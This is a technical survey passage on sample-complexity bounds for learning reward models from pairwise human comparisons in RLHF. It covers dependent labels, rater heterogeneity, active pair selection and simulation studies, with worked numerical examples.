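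A fast rate can carry over to the language model trained on the reward. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), Zhao, Ye and colleagues study the usual training objective, the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They show that the shortfall in this objective is at most proportional to the mean squared error of the learned reward. If the reference model's responses cover the possibilities well enough, the number of comparisons needed for a small shortfall ε grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in earlier analyses. Their lower bound also grows like 1/ε.

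### The exponential cost of large rewards

The bounds on both distance and excess loss have γ in the denominator, and γ falls almost exponentially with B. The table shows how many comparisons the bounds require with three features and δ = 0.05.

| B | γ | For an error of 0.1 in reward differences | For an excess loss of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 34,000 | 17,800 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 8.5 million | 282,000 |
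| 10 | 0.000045 | 180 billion | 41 million |

The middle column grows faster because it depends on 1/γ², while the last column depends on 1/γ. Zhao and colleagues also have a factor exp(B) in their number of comparisons, which they attribute to the S-shaped preference function and call common in the literature. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, trace the factor to the Fisher information, the standard measure of how much information a label gives about a parameter. For one comparison this is p(1 − p), which is tiny when nearly all raters agree.

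However, γ is the curvature on the most lopsided pair that the limits allow, and most pairs may be much closer. Suppose the features follow a standard normal distribution and w* has length 10. Reward differences then have a standard deviation of 10, but about 8% of them lie between −1 and 1, where raters often disagree. The average curvature is about 0.039 at right angles to w* and 0.0012 along it, both far above 0.000045. Because the curvature is lower along w*, the length of w* is harder to learn than its direction.

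Chardon and colleagues describe how the known bounds depend on the distribution of the features. For features with light tails, a general result bounds the excess loss by exp(cB)·d/n for some constant c, and requires n to be at least exp(cB)·d. For normally distributed features, Ostrovskii and Bach replaced the exponential factor in the loss with B³ in 2021, and Chardon and colleagues improve on that. They also extend their guarantees to other feature distributions that satisfy a margin condition in two dimensions. But assuming only light tails makes some exponential dependence on B unavoidable. The feature differences between chatbot responses need not be normally distributed, so a developer would have to check how the reward differences in the actual data are distributed.

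Choosing which pairs to compare can also avoid the exponential scaling. If raters compare each new response with a terrible one, a good response and an excellent one both win nearly every time, so the labels barely distinguish them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) base their algorithm, SE-POPO, on this observation in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. SE-POPO trains a language model in several intervals. Within each interval, a fixed model supplies the second response in every pair, and the model trained in that interval takes over this role in the next.

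The key lemma behind SE-POPO concerns a response whose reward is at most 1 above its opponent's. The gap between its reward and that of the best possible response is at most 20 times the reward range, multiplied by how much more likely the best response is to beat the same opponent. Because this factor is proportional to the range instead of exponential in it, the number of comparisons grows only polynomially with the range, which an earlier paper had posed as an open problem. The guarantee covers the reward of the final model's responses, not the weights. It also requires the developer to collect labels during training, so it does not apply to an existing data set.

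Sriraman and Block instead measure error as the share of response pairs that the learned reward ranks differently from the true one, with ties counting half. Doubling all rewards leaves this share unchanged, and giving a response a reward of 8 rather than 10 makes no difference if it outranks the other response either way. They assume this error is small and study what follows, so a developer cannot use their results to decide how many comparisons to collect.

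### Nonlinear rewards

In a neural network, changing the weights also changes the features. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the bound then has a term that does not shrink as n grows. This term is proportional to a limit on the second derivatives of the reward with respect to the weights. They leave open whether a better proof could remove the term.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove it under further conditions in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. (The paper's header is dated March 2025, but Transactions on Machine Learning Research lists it under 2026.) For a nonlinear reward, the second derivative of the empirical loss has an extra term, an average of label errors multiplied by second derivatives of the reward. Zhu and colleagues bound this average by its largest possible value, but the label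 errors have mean zero, so they should cancel as n grows.

A Taylor expansion evaluates the extra part at a point between w* and ŵ. This point depends on the labels, which is also why the short proof fails. Chen and colleagues split the extra part into its value at w* and its change between w* and the other point. The value at w* is an average that shrinks like n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. The change is at most a constant times the distance between the two points. Together, these bounds give a quadratic inequality for ‖Δ‖_Σ, which holds only if ‖Δ‖_Σ is either small, of order √(d/n), or large. A sufficiently small B rules out the large values.

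The theorem's conditions are severe. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ, now built from gradients of the reward, must be positive, which is impossible when the network has more weights than there are comparisons, as large reward models do. The limit on B is even more restrictive. If the network has 84 weights, like the one in the paper's experiment, and the constants limiting the reward's derivatives all equal 1, B must be below 0.00003. Almost any smooth reward is nearly linear over a region that small. For exactly linear rewards, the rate is the same as in the lemma of Zhu and colleagues. The new bound looks tighter in that case because the comparison between the two bounds holds the correction λ fixed as n grows.

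The smallest eigenvalue may still be a useful guide to collecting data. Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on 100 comparisons for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is known. The model agreed with 73.4% of 10,000 preferences generated from the true reward. Agreement rose to 77.4% with 50 more trajectories chosen at random, and to 96.4% with 50 chosen by an algorithm that tries to raise the smallest eigenvalue.

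### Lower bounds

Apart from constants and the factor γ, no estimator can improve on an error of order √(d/n) when n is large enough. The case of one feature and x = 1 shows why. Suppose the labels come from one of two populations of raters, one with w* = h and the other with w* = −h. If an estimator's error were always less than h, its estimate would always have the right sign, which would identify the population.

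How well anyone can tell the populations apart depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their labels. For one comparison, the divergence is h(2σ(h) − 1), which is at most h²/2. Divergences add over independent comparisons, so for n of them the total is at most nh²/2. Setting h = 1/√n makes this bound 1/2. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two populations assign to any event differ by at most √(1/4) = 1/2. The probabilities of estimating the wrong sign in the two populations therefore add up to at least 1/2. In at least one population, the estimate has at least a 1/4 chance of being off by 1/√n or more, which is 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons.

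The same calculation shows that the exponential factor can be unavoidable when nearly all raters agree on every pair. Suppose the true weight is either 9 or 10. Out of 10,000 raters, an average of 1.2 dissent in the first population and 0.5 in the second. The total divergence is only 0.33, so in at least one population any estimator is off by 0.5 or more about 30% of the time.

Suppose there are d features and each x is one of the d coordinate directions, equally often, so that each weight affects only n/d of the comparisons. Suppose also that every weight is either √(d/n) or −√(d/n). Then any estimator's mean squared error in the reward differences, averaged over all combinations of signs, is at least d/(4n). These weight vectors have length d/√n, which is within B = 2 only if n is at least d²/4. With 10,000 comparisons, the construction works for up to 200 features, which is close to where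 the dimension-free bound became the tightest in the table of distances.

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove minimax bounds for a fixed list of items with one score each. These bounds concern the error of the best possible estimator on the population that is worst for it. The upper and lower bounds match up to constants, and both depend on which pairs the raters compare, through the eigenvalues of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix. In this setting, the design matrix Σ is the Laplacian divided by n. Zhu and colleagues describe their lemma as a generalisation of this upper bound to arbitrary features, and say a similar lower-bound argument shows it is optimal.

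The choice of pairs affects the error even when the graph is connected. Suppose ten responses have nearly equal scores that sum to zero. If the n comparisons are spread evenly over all 45 pairs, the sum of the squared errors in the scores averages about 162/n for large n. If every comparison is between one reference response and one of the other nine, the average is about 292/n. If the responses are arranged in a row and raters compare only neighbours, it is about 594/n, because errors accumulate along the row.

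Comparing everything with one reference response works only because winning percentages determine scores under the Bradley–Terry model. If the responses merely have a true order, and the better of two always wins with the same probability, say 70%, comparisons with the reference show which responses are better or worse than it, but not the order within either group. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves more generally that, under the weaker assumption, a connected graph does not allow accurate estimation if it has a large set of items that are never compared with one another, however many labels there are.

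Zhu and colleagues also prove a worst-case lower bound of order √(d/n) on the reward lost when a learned model chooses the responses. An estimator that lowers the estimated reward of responses poorly covered by the data achieves this rate, while picking the response with the highest learned reward can fail. The loss on a particular problem may be much smaller. Chen and Tan give an algorithm for linear rewards whose expected loss falls exponentially with n, at a rate that depends on the gap in reward between the best response to each prompt and the others. When that gap is large, a developer can find the best response long before the weights are accurate.

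## Proofs for labels that are not independent

The labels in a comparison dataset are rarely all independent. One rater may have supplied hundreds of them, a single ranking may have produced ten, and an algorithm may have chosen later questions based on earlier answers. Versions of Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities still hold for such data, but n must often be the number of raters or prompts instead of the number of labels.

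### Many labels from few raters

Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population of users, each label k comparisons. A rater who dislikes long answers will dislike them every time, so labels from the same rater are dependent. Barreto and colleagues handle this dependence by first averaging each rater's losses. For a weight vector fixed in advance, the m averages are independent, and Bernstein's inequality applies to them.

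The variance of one rater's average has two parts. V_within is the variance of the loss across one rater's labels, averaged over raters. V_between is the variance, from rater to rater, of the mean loss. Averaging k labels divides only the first part by k, so the variance is V_within/k + V_between. With the loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, solving Bernstein's inequality for the gap gives their Proposition 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

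|L(w) − L̂(w)| ≤ (g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/k + V_between))) / (3m), where g = ln(2/δ).

Take V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so that g = 3.689. For 100 raters with 100 labels each, the variance is 0.0004 + 0.01 = 0.0104, and the bound is

(3.689 + √(13.6 + 69.1)) / 300 = 0.043.

The table divides the same 10,000 labels in other ways.

| Raters | Labels per rater | Standard deviation of the gap | Bound |
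|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0037 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0022 | 0.006 |

(For the running example's loss, which has a range of 2, these variances correspond to 0.16 and 0.04, and the gaps double.)

Collecting infinitely many labels from each of the same 100 raters would lower the bound only from 0.0426 to 0.0421, because V_between remains. The bound is the same for 261 raters who give one label each as for 100 raters who give 100 each.

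Ignoring the dependence produces a false guarantee. Treating the 10,000 labels from 100 raters as independent draws, with a total variance of 0.05, gives a bound of 0.006. But the gap has a standard deviation of 0.010, so it would exceed this bound in more than half of all data sets.

For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest with one label per rater, and Barreto and colleagues suggest recruiting enough raters to do this where feasible. But if finding and training a rater costs as much as c labels, the variance for a given budget is lowest at about √(c · V_within / V_between) labels per rater. With c = 100 and the variances above, this gives 20 labels per rater.

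The floor applies to the loss over the whole population of users. A developer who only needs to predict the same 100 raters on new prompts can ignore V_between, and more labels from those raters then help in the usual way.

### The empirical minimiser when raters repeat

Proposition 1 does not cover ŵ, for the reasons that sank the short proof. Proposition 2 does, by using Bernstein's inequality in the grid argument. If N_α is the covering number at spacing α, measured in the loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

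L(ŵ) − L(w*) ≤ 2 · [(g_α + √(g_α² + 18m·g_α(V_within/k + V_between))) / (3m) + 2α], where g_α = ln(2N_α/δ).

The two variances are now those of the predictor in the class whose loss varies most, and α can be chosen to minimize the bound. With the three features of the running example and the same variances, the excess loss is at most 0.35 for 100 raters who give 100 labels each, and at most 0.038 for 10,000 raters who give one label each.

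An appendix uses Rademacher complexity instead of the cover, so the bound no longer depends on the number of features. Its two leading terms, 2B/√m and 3√(ln(6/δ)/(2m)), depend on the number of raters, m, but not on how many labels each rater gives. For B = 2 and 100 raters, they add up to 0.86.

A reward model that takes the user's identity as an input can lower the floor itself. V_between measures how unevenly a predictor's loss falls on different people, and it is small for a predictor that fits everyone about equally well. Personalisation requires a larger class of predictors, and if all users agree, it gains nothing and may need more data. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a trade-off between bias, from pooling people who differ, and variance, from fitting each person on fewer labels. With three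 features and 100 labels from one rater, the gradient argument guarantees only that the error in reward differences is at most 1.84, ten times the limit for 10,000 labels. Park and colleagues therefore give each rater a separate short weight vector but learn the features from everyone's labels together.

### Experiments with simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues tested a model of this type, which they call a reward-feature model, on UltraFeedback, with 60,829 training pairs and 985 test pairs. They trained Google's language model Gemma 1.1 2B to produce a set of features, with one weight vector per rater. Each simulated rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs, and always preferred the response with the higher total. The reward-feature model was not given these properties. After training, they fitted a new weight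 vector for each of 500 raters who were not part of the training.

In the standard setting, 60 raters supplied the training labels and each property had a 70% chance of being liked. A reward model that did not distinguish between raters predicted 62.6% of the new users' preferences. Refitting only its last layer to ten labels from each user gave 62.9%, while the reward-feature model with 32 features reached 70.5% from the same ten labels. Features learned without regard to who gave each label were therefore of little use for telling users apart. The reward-feature model's accuracy was barely above chance with one label, at 54.8%, and rose to 76.6% with 30 labels and 79.0% with 90.

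Accuracy on new users also rose as the number of raters went from 20 to 100, as the theory predicts. However, Barreto and colleagues lengthened the training in proportion, so each rater still gave about the same number of labels and the total number of labels rose too. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether spreading a fixed number of labels over more people helps. When they drew the raters from a different distribution than the users, both models did worse, and the drop was much larger for the one that ignored identities. The proofs assume that raters are a random sample of users, so they don't cover this case.

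These experiments used no human labels. In the closest substitute, public reward models (eight for UltraFeedback and ten for a second data set) served as the raters, and each took a turn as the new user. The reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but only after the removal of every pair on which at most two of the models disagreed with the majority.

### Raters who want different things, and raters who don't try

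Collecting one label per rater is the best design for estimating the expected loss, but it can be the worst for learning what people want on average. Suppose 30% of users prefer response A by a reward difference of 3, and 70% prefer response B by a difference of 1. On average, A's reward is higher by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2. Yet A wins only 0.3 × 0.953 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 47% of the comparisons, because the logistic function flattens out at large differences, so the minority's stronger preference raises A's win rate only slightly. With one label per user, these data are indistinguishable from data from a population in which everyone slightly prefers B.

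Repeated labels from the same user can distinguish the two populations. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that on the order of ln(1/Δ) repeats per user and task are necessary and sufficient, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must resolve. If A wins j of r repeats, one of their methods estimates the reward difference as H_j − H_(r−j), where H_j = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j. The mean of this estimate equals the sum of the first r terms of an infinite series for the log-odds, and the remaining terms shrink exponentially with r. In the example above, the average over users has the correct sign from r = 8 onwards. Averaging each user's constrained maximum likelihood estimate instead can require on the order of 1/Δ² repeats.

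These results assume that a user who sees the same pair eight times answers afresh each time. People remember their answers, so the repeats may carry much less information. Platforms also rarely collect repeated answers. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 data set from the chatbot-comparison site LM Arena with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

Careless or hostile raters cause a different problem. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), rater s prefers the first response with probability σ(β_s · reward difference). A competent rater has β_s = 1, one who clicks at random has β_s = 0, and one who deliberately answers the wrong way round has β_s = −1. The courteous email reply has a true reward difference of 1.1, so competent raters prefer it 75% of the time. If a fifth of the raters click at random, the pooled preference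 falls to 70%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.85. If that fifth deliberately answers the wrong way round instead, the difference shrinks to 0.62. More labels don't correct this, because they bring ŵ closer to a w* that is itself wrong.

Shejole and colleagues estimate the rewards and every rater's β_s together, without test questions whose answers are known. Their algorithm alternates between the two, and they prove that the likelihood never falls and that the algorithm converges to a stationary point. This result does not bound the distance between the estimated and true rewards at a given n. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β_s also leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the correct signs without the assumption that honest raters outweigh hostile ones.

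### Rankings split into pairs

Ranking several responses to one prompt is quicker than comparing them two at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, and Zhu and colleagues report that InstructGPT's developers fitted their reward model to such pairs. But the pairs are not independent, because a rater who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

The remedy is again to average first, this time over the pairs from each prompt. With 1,000 prompts and five responses each, there are 10,000 pairs but only 1,000 independent averages. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a gap of 0.086 in the running example instead of 0.027. (If the same few people ranked all the prompts, even the prompts are not independent, and m should count people.)

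That is the worst case, and the extra pairs do carry information. Suppose the K responses are equally good, so that every order is equally likely. The gap depends only on the part of the loss that involves the labels. For one prompt, this part is minus half the sum, over responses, of the reward multiplied by the difference between wins and losses. The variance of that sum is (K + 1)/3 times what it would be if the labels were independent. A ranking of five responses therefore contains ten pairs but is worth only five independent comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs but is worth about 11. The value of a ranking grows roughly in proportion to K, although the number of pairs grows like K².

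Zhu and colleagues prove a distance bound for weights fitted to the split pairs. It has the same form as their lemma for single comparisons, with n as the number of ranked prompts, and it does not improve with K, the number of responses per prompt. They also prove a bound for the weights that maximise the likelihood of the whole ranking under the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response. Apart from a difference in γ, this second bound is K² times as large as the first, or 25 times for five responses.

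The comparison is misleading, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, because the factor probably comes from a loose proof. They show that the full likelihood is more efficient for large samples. When the responses are equally good, their variance formulas imply that splitting into pairs loses about 8% of the information with five responses and 12.5% with nine. In simulations, *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) also found larger errors when rankings were split into pairs than when they were used whole. Splitting was also slower, because the time to compute each gradient grows with K² instead of K.

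### Comparisons chosen in the light of earlier answers

An algorithm that learns actively uses the labels so far to decide which pair to show next. The deviations D₁, …, Dₙ of a fixed weight vector are then dependent, but each still has mean zero given everything that happened before it. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence, and Hoeffding's proof needs nothing more. Condition on the first n − 1 comparisons and write

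E[exp(s(D₁ + … + Dₙ))] = E[exp(s(D₁ + … + Dₙ₋₁)) · E[exp(sDₙ) | past]].

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the inner mean by exp(s²R²/8), whatever the past was. Applying this bound to remove the comparisons one at a time gives exp(ns²R²/8), the same bound as for independent comparisons, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The result is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. With 10,000 adaptively chosen comparisons, the gap at a fixed w is still at most 0.027.

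L(w) is now the average expected loss on the pairs the algorithm chose, which may be unusually difficult, rather than the expected loss on the pairs users will see.

The inequality also requires the developer to fix n in advance. Suppose two responses are equally good and the developer asks for a second label only if the first favours response A. A's share of the labels is then 0 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so its mean is 0.375 even though each label is a fair coin flip. The sum of the deviations still has mean zero, but dividing it by a number that depends on the labels introduces a bias. A developer who wants to stop whenever the results look good enough can take a union bound over all sample sizes, allotting failure probability δ/(n(n + 1)) to size n. At 10,000 comparisons, this raises the bound from 0.027 to 0.067.

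The gradient argument's bound on the distance between the weights applies unchanged if all the pairs could be listed before anyone gives a label. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing responses whose feature difference x is poorly covered so far, by choosing the pair with the largest xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x. This rule uses only the features, so with a fixed pool of responses the developer could list every pair in advance, and the bound holds.

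If the choice of pairs depends on the labels, for instance because the algorithm selects pairs that the current model cannot rank confidently, then Σ depends on the labels too. The noise is no longer a fixed projection of independent errors, so that step of the proof fails. It can be replaced with a 2011 inequality by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári for self-normalised martingales. This changes the bound on the noise from d + 2√(d ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ) to d · ln(1 + n/d) + 2 ln(1/δ). For three features and 10,000 comparisons, the bound rises from 15.0 to 30.3, and the limit on the error in reward differences rises from 0.18 to 0.26. The new limit holds at all sample sizes at once, so the developer may stop collecting comparisons at any time. Elahi and colleagues' algorithm needs an argument of this type.

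### Fresh labels in every round

Some algorithms avoid the difficulty by never using a label twice. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a language model on human judgments without a reward model, and require every version that runs during training to satisfy harmlessness constraints. In each round, the current model writes new responses, and people judge whether each one is harmless enough. The algorithm converts the share of positive answers for each response into an estimated margin of safety and averages these margins. It then takes a step small enough to keep the true margin positive.

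As with held-out comparisons, the current model was fixed before the new labels were collected, so given the earlier rounds, the new margins are independent draws and the ordinary Hoeffding inequality applies to their average. With m constraints, each round needs 2m + 1 estimates (a margin and a gradient for each constraint, and a gradient for helpfulness). Chen and colleagues bound the gradients with a vector version of Bernstein's inequality and give each estimate failure probability δ/(2m + 1). By a union bound, all the estimates in a given round are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ, and those in all T rounds are accurate with probability at least 1 − Tδ.

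The union bound increases the number of samples only modestly. For three constraints, 2,000 rounds and a total failure probability of 0.05, it raises ln(2/δ) from 3.7 to 13.2 for each estimate, so the Hoeffding step needs 3.6 times as many samples. The method needs so many human judgments mainly because it requires fresh labels. The number of judgments grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the allowed shortfall in helpfulness, so halving ε requires at least 256 times as many.

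In a small simulated problem with three constraints, no version of the model broke a constraint in ten runs at either of two noise levels, while about two thirds of the versions produced by an earlier method did. In a test that adjusted eight parameters of a 3-billion-parameter language model, no version broke a constraint, compared with 43.5% of those from the earlier method, though the earlier method ended with more helpful responses. Simulated evaluators gave all the answers. At the lower noise level, each run of the small problem used about 1.3 billion answers.

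Even so, the theorem does not cover these runs. With the small problem's settings, the Hoeffding term in the theorem's error margin is about 91, while the margins of safety start between 0.26 and 0.52. The experiments must have used far smaller error margins than the proof requires.

Fresh labels also do not help if the raters drift. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies raters whose preference probabilities may each deviate from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over training, in a way that can depend on the history. Apart from constants and logarithms, the total reward lost during training is then √(episodes/raters) + ω, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With 10,000 episodes and 25 raters, the first term is 20. Once ω exceeds 20, an average deviation of only 0.002 per episode, hiring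 more raters reduces the loss only slightly. Pooling the labels as if they were all unbiased can raise the loss to order ω√episodes, or 2,000 in this example. Shi and colleagues avoid this by giving less weight to comparisons where a small bias could do the most damage.

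## Simulations in which the true reward is known

The distance bounds limit how far the learned weights can be from the true weights, w*. When people supply the labels, nobody can observe w*, so a developer can count how often the learned reward agrees with new human labels but cannot measure this distance. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true reward, generates labels from it by computer, and measures the distance directly. Although this doesn't show how real raters behave, it does show whether the error falls with n at the rate in a theorem, and how far the guaranteed limit lies above the actual error.

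### A linear reward and four responses

Zhu and colleagues tested their distance lemma on a problem with four responses, three features and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n simulated comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. The last two columns of the table give the approximate rewards learned when n is large, one column for each possible label of the comparison between responses 2 and 3.

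| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward if 2 beats 3 | Learned reward if 3 beats 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so nearly all the labels are about the second weight. The first weight depends on a single label, which pushes it as far as the length limit of 2 and the sum-to-zero rule allow. This weight ends up near 1.36 if response 2 wins, which happens 27% of the time, and near −1.46 otherwise.

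The simulations used between 10 and 500 comparisons, with 100 repetitions at each size. The error in the Σ norm shrank towards zero, as the lemma implies. Its root mean square, from a large-sample calculation, is 2.4/√n, or 0.11 with 500 comparisons. However, part of this convergence involves no learning, because the first weight stays wrong by about 0.46 or 2.36 however large n is. That error counts for less in the Σ norm as n grows only because the one comparison that covers the first weight becomes a smaller share of the data. The ordinary distance between ŵ and w* stays near 0.65 or 3.3.

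That error matters when the learned reward is used to choose a response. If response 2 won its only comparison, response 1 or 2 has the highest learned reward, and choosing it loses at least 1 in true reward. The average loss therefore never falls below 0.27. Zhu and colleagues' simulation confirmed that the loss does not vanish when the response with the highest learned reward is chosen, but that it does vanish under a pessimistic rule, which first subtracts from each learned reward a margin for its uncertainty.

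The pessimistic rule's performance depends on the size of the margin. If the bound on the error in the Σ norm is c/√n, the margin is about c for response 1, c/√n for response 4 and zero for response 3, whose features are all zero. A c of around 1.5 is enough to rule out response 1, but the gradient argument guarantees the bound with c = 17.1 (for two covered directions and δ = 0.05). With that value, the rule would typically choose response 3, and lose 0.1, until 17.1/√n fell below 0.1 at about 29,000 comparisons. The reported loss vanished within 500 comparisons, so the simulation presumably used a much smaller c.

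The result also depends on a reference vector that the method subtracts from all features before computing the margins. The calculation above sets this vector to zero, as the proof does. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here belongs to response 2. With that vector and c = 17.1, the method would choose response 1 or 2 and lose at least 1.

In a second experiment, they drew three-dimensional features and weights from a normal distribution and simulated 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses. The error fell as the number of rankings grew, both for weights fitted to whole rankings and for weights fitted to the pairs in each ranking. It was lower for weights fitted to whole rankings, and the difference was larger with nine responses than with four.

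### Scores from a neural network

Pukdee and colleagues replaced the linear reward with a small neural network. Their simulation has 16 items, each a random vector of 128 numbers, and every item serves as both a prompt and a response. The network turns each item into eight numbers. The true score of a response to a prompt is the cosine similarity between the network's outputs for the two, which lies between −1 and 1. The learner is a network of the same design with about 4,400 weights, so it can represent the true scores exactly.

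The simulation draws the loser of each comparison uniformly from the 16 responses and the winner with probability proportional to exp(score). The odds that response a beats response b are then exp(score of a − score of b), so the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Their theory links accuracy, the share of pairs ranked in the true order, to two properties of the problem. One is the margin, the difference between two true scores. To test this, they replaced each prompt's scores with 16 equally spaced values in the same order, which raised the smallest margin to 0.125. Accuracy rose, especially in small samples and on the pairs that had been closest. The closest pairs were still hard to rank, because at a margin of 0.125 the better response wins only 53% of comparisons. The network generally cannot represent the equally spaced scores, because cosine similarity is symmetric and ranks are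 not, so this test is not covered by the version of the theorem that assumes a representable reward.

The other property is the connectivity λ, which measures how well the training pairs cover the test pairs. Pukdee and colleagues varied it by drawing losers with probability proportional to exp(α · score) and adjusting the winners so that the true scores stayed the same. Connectivity was 3.3 when losers were drawn uniformly (α = 0) and peaked at about 4.0 for α = −0.5. It fell to 0.03 at α = −16 and 0.006 at α = 16. At α = 16, a response with a score of 0.5 is about 3,000 times less likely to be drawn as the loser than one with a score of 1, so the labels give almost no information about ordinary responses.

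Accuracy was poor whenever connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to λ being a worst-case measure, since a low value means that some rewards are hard to learn, but perhaps not the true one. That would explain good accuracy at low connectivity, which is the opposite of what they found. A more likely reason is that the bound is too loose at these sample sizes to guarantee anything, even when λ is high.

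They also searched for the distribution of losers that maximises λ. The search raised connectivity at every reward scale but improved accuracy only when the rewards were large. When they were small, nearly every comparison was close to a coin flip, and better coverage could not compensate. The search requires the true scores, so a developer with human raters could not run it as it stands.

### How the network's error falls with n

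Pukdee and colleagues measured the root-mean-square error of the learned scores at six sample sizes and averaged it over five random seeds. The table also gives two reference curves that start from the same error at n = 128.

| Comparisons | Bradley–Terry labels | Labels with cycles | If error fell like n^(−1/4) | If error fell like n^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
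| 512 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.171 | 0.121 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.121 | 0.061 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.086 | 0.030 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.061 | 0.015 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.008 |

With Bradley–Terry labels, 1,024 times as much data reduced the error by a factor of only 2.46. Since ln 2.46 / ln 1,024 = 0.13, the error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.13). The variation between seeds makes this exponent uncertain by about 0.03, and a line fitted through all six points gives −0.15.

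Their theorem bounds the squared error by a term of order n^(−1/2), so the bound on the error itself is of order n^(−1/4) and falls 5.7-fold over this range. The error fell more slowly, which is consistent with the theorem as long as the error stays below the bound.

The error may have fallen slowly partly because it started low. Estimating the 16 scores for each prompt separately by maximum likelihood, without the network, would give a large-sample error of about 22/√n, or 31/√n if the score of each item as a response to itself were the fixed point. At n = 128 both exceed 1.9, while the network's error was 0.24. The network's outputs are limited to the range from −1 to 1, and all prompts share its weights, so its error was already small before it had learned much. The error did not fall between 128 and 512 comparisons.

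At the other end of the range, with 131,072 comparisons, separate estimates would have an error of 0.06 to 0.09, below the network's 0.098. The labels therefore contained enough information for a smaller error, and the training procedure probably failed to extract it. The theorem assumes that the learner finds the network with the lowest empirical loss, but gradient descent may not find it.

The training details also make the slope harder to interpret. Every network trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. If the batch size was fixed, the network with the largest data set received about a thousand times as many updates as the one with the smallest, so the amount of training changed along with n. Pukdee and colleagues also chose the learning rate from three values using 2,048 validation comparisons. At the final error of about 0.1, a network's expected loss is only about 0.002 above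 that of the true scores, and the sampling error of this difference is about 0.0015, so the validation comparisons were barely enough to distinguish such a network from a perfect one. Longer training and a larger validation set would test both explanations.

The third column of the table comes from raters who violate the Bradley–Terry model. For up to 20 triples of responses per prompt, Pukdee and colleagues made a beat b, b beat c and c beat a slightly more often than the scores imply. Each response gains as much from one opponent as it loses to the other, so the best-fitting scores stay the same. The learned scores approached them about as quickly as before, but the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 0.066 at the largest sample size, compared with 0.028 for Bradley–Terry labels. The error remained larger because no set of scores can represent such a cycle.

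### A grid-world and a replaced constant

Elahi and colleagues also set the true weights, but their plots show the reward the learning agent collected instead of the distance to w*. The agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid for 50 steps, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.91. It should pick up three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a danger cell. At the end of each episode, the simulated rater gives one of four or six scores, based on seven features such as the distance to the goal and which coins the agent picked up.

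The agent reportedly learned an optimal policy over 20 runs of 6,000 episodes. Replacing some of the scores with random ones slowed the learning, and more noise slowed it further.

The algorithm is meant to be optimistic. It adds a confidence width to the estimated reward of every trajectory and caps the result at the highest score, K − 1. The theoretical width is

(4K exp(4B) / (ηκ)) · √(R² ln(4/δ) / (2n)),

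where η = exp(−4B)/2, R = ln K + 2B, and κ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. As explained earlier, κ is actually zero, so take the smallest non-zero eigenvalue and suppose it is 0.1. With K = 4, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is

16 × 54.6 / (0.00916 × 0.1) = 954,000,

and the second is 5.01/√n. The width is therefore about 4.8 million/√n.

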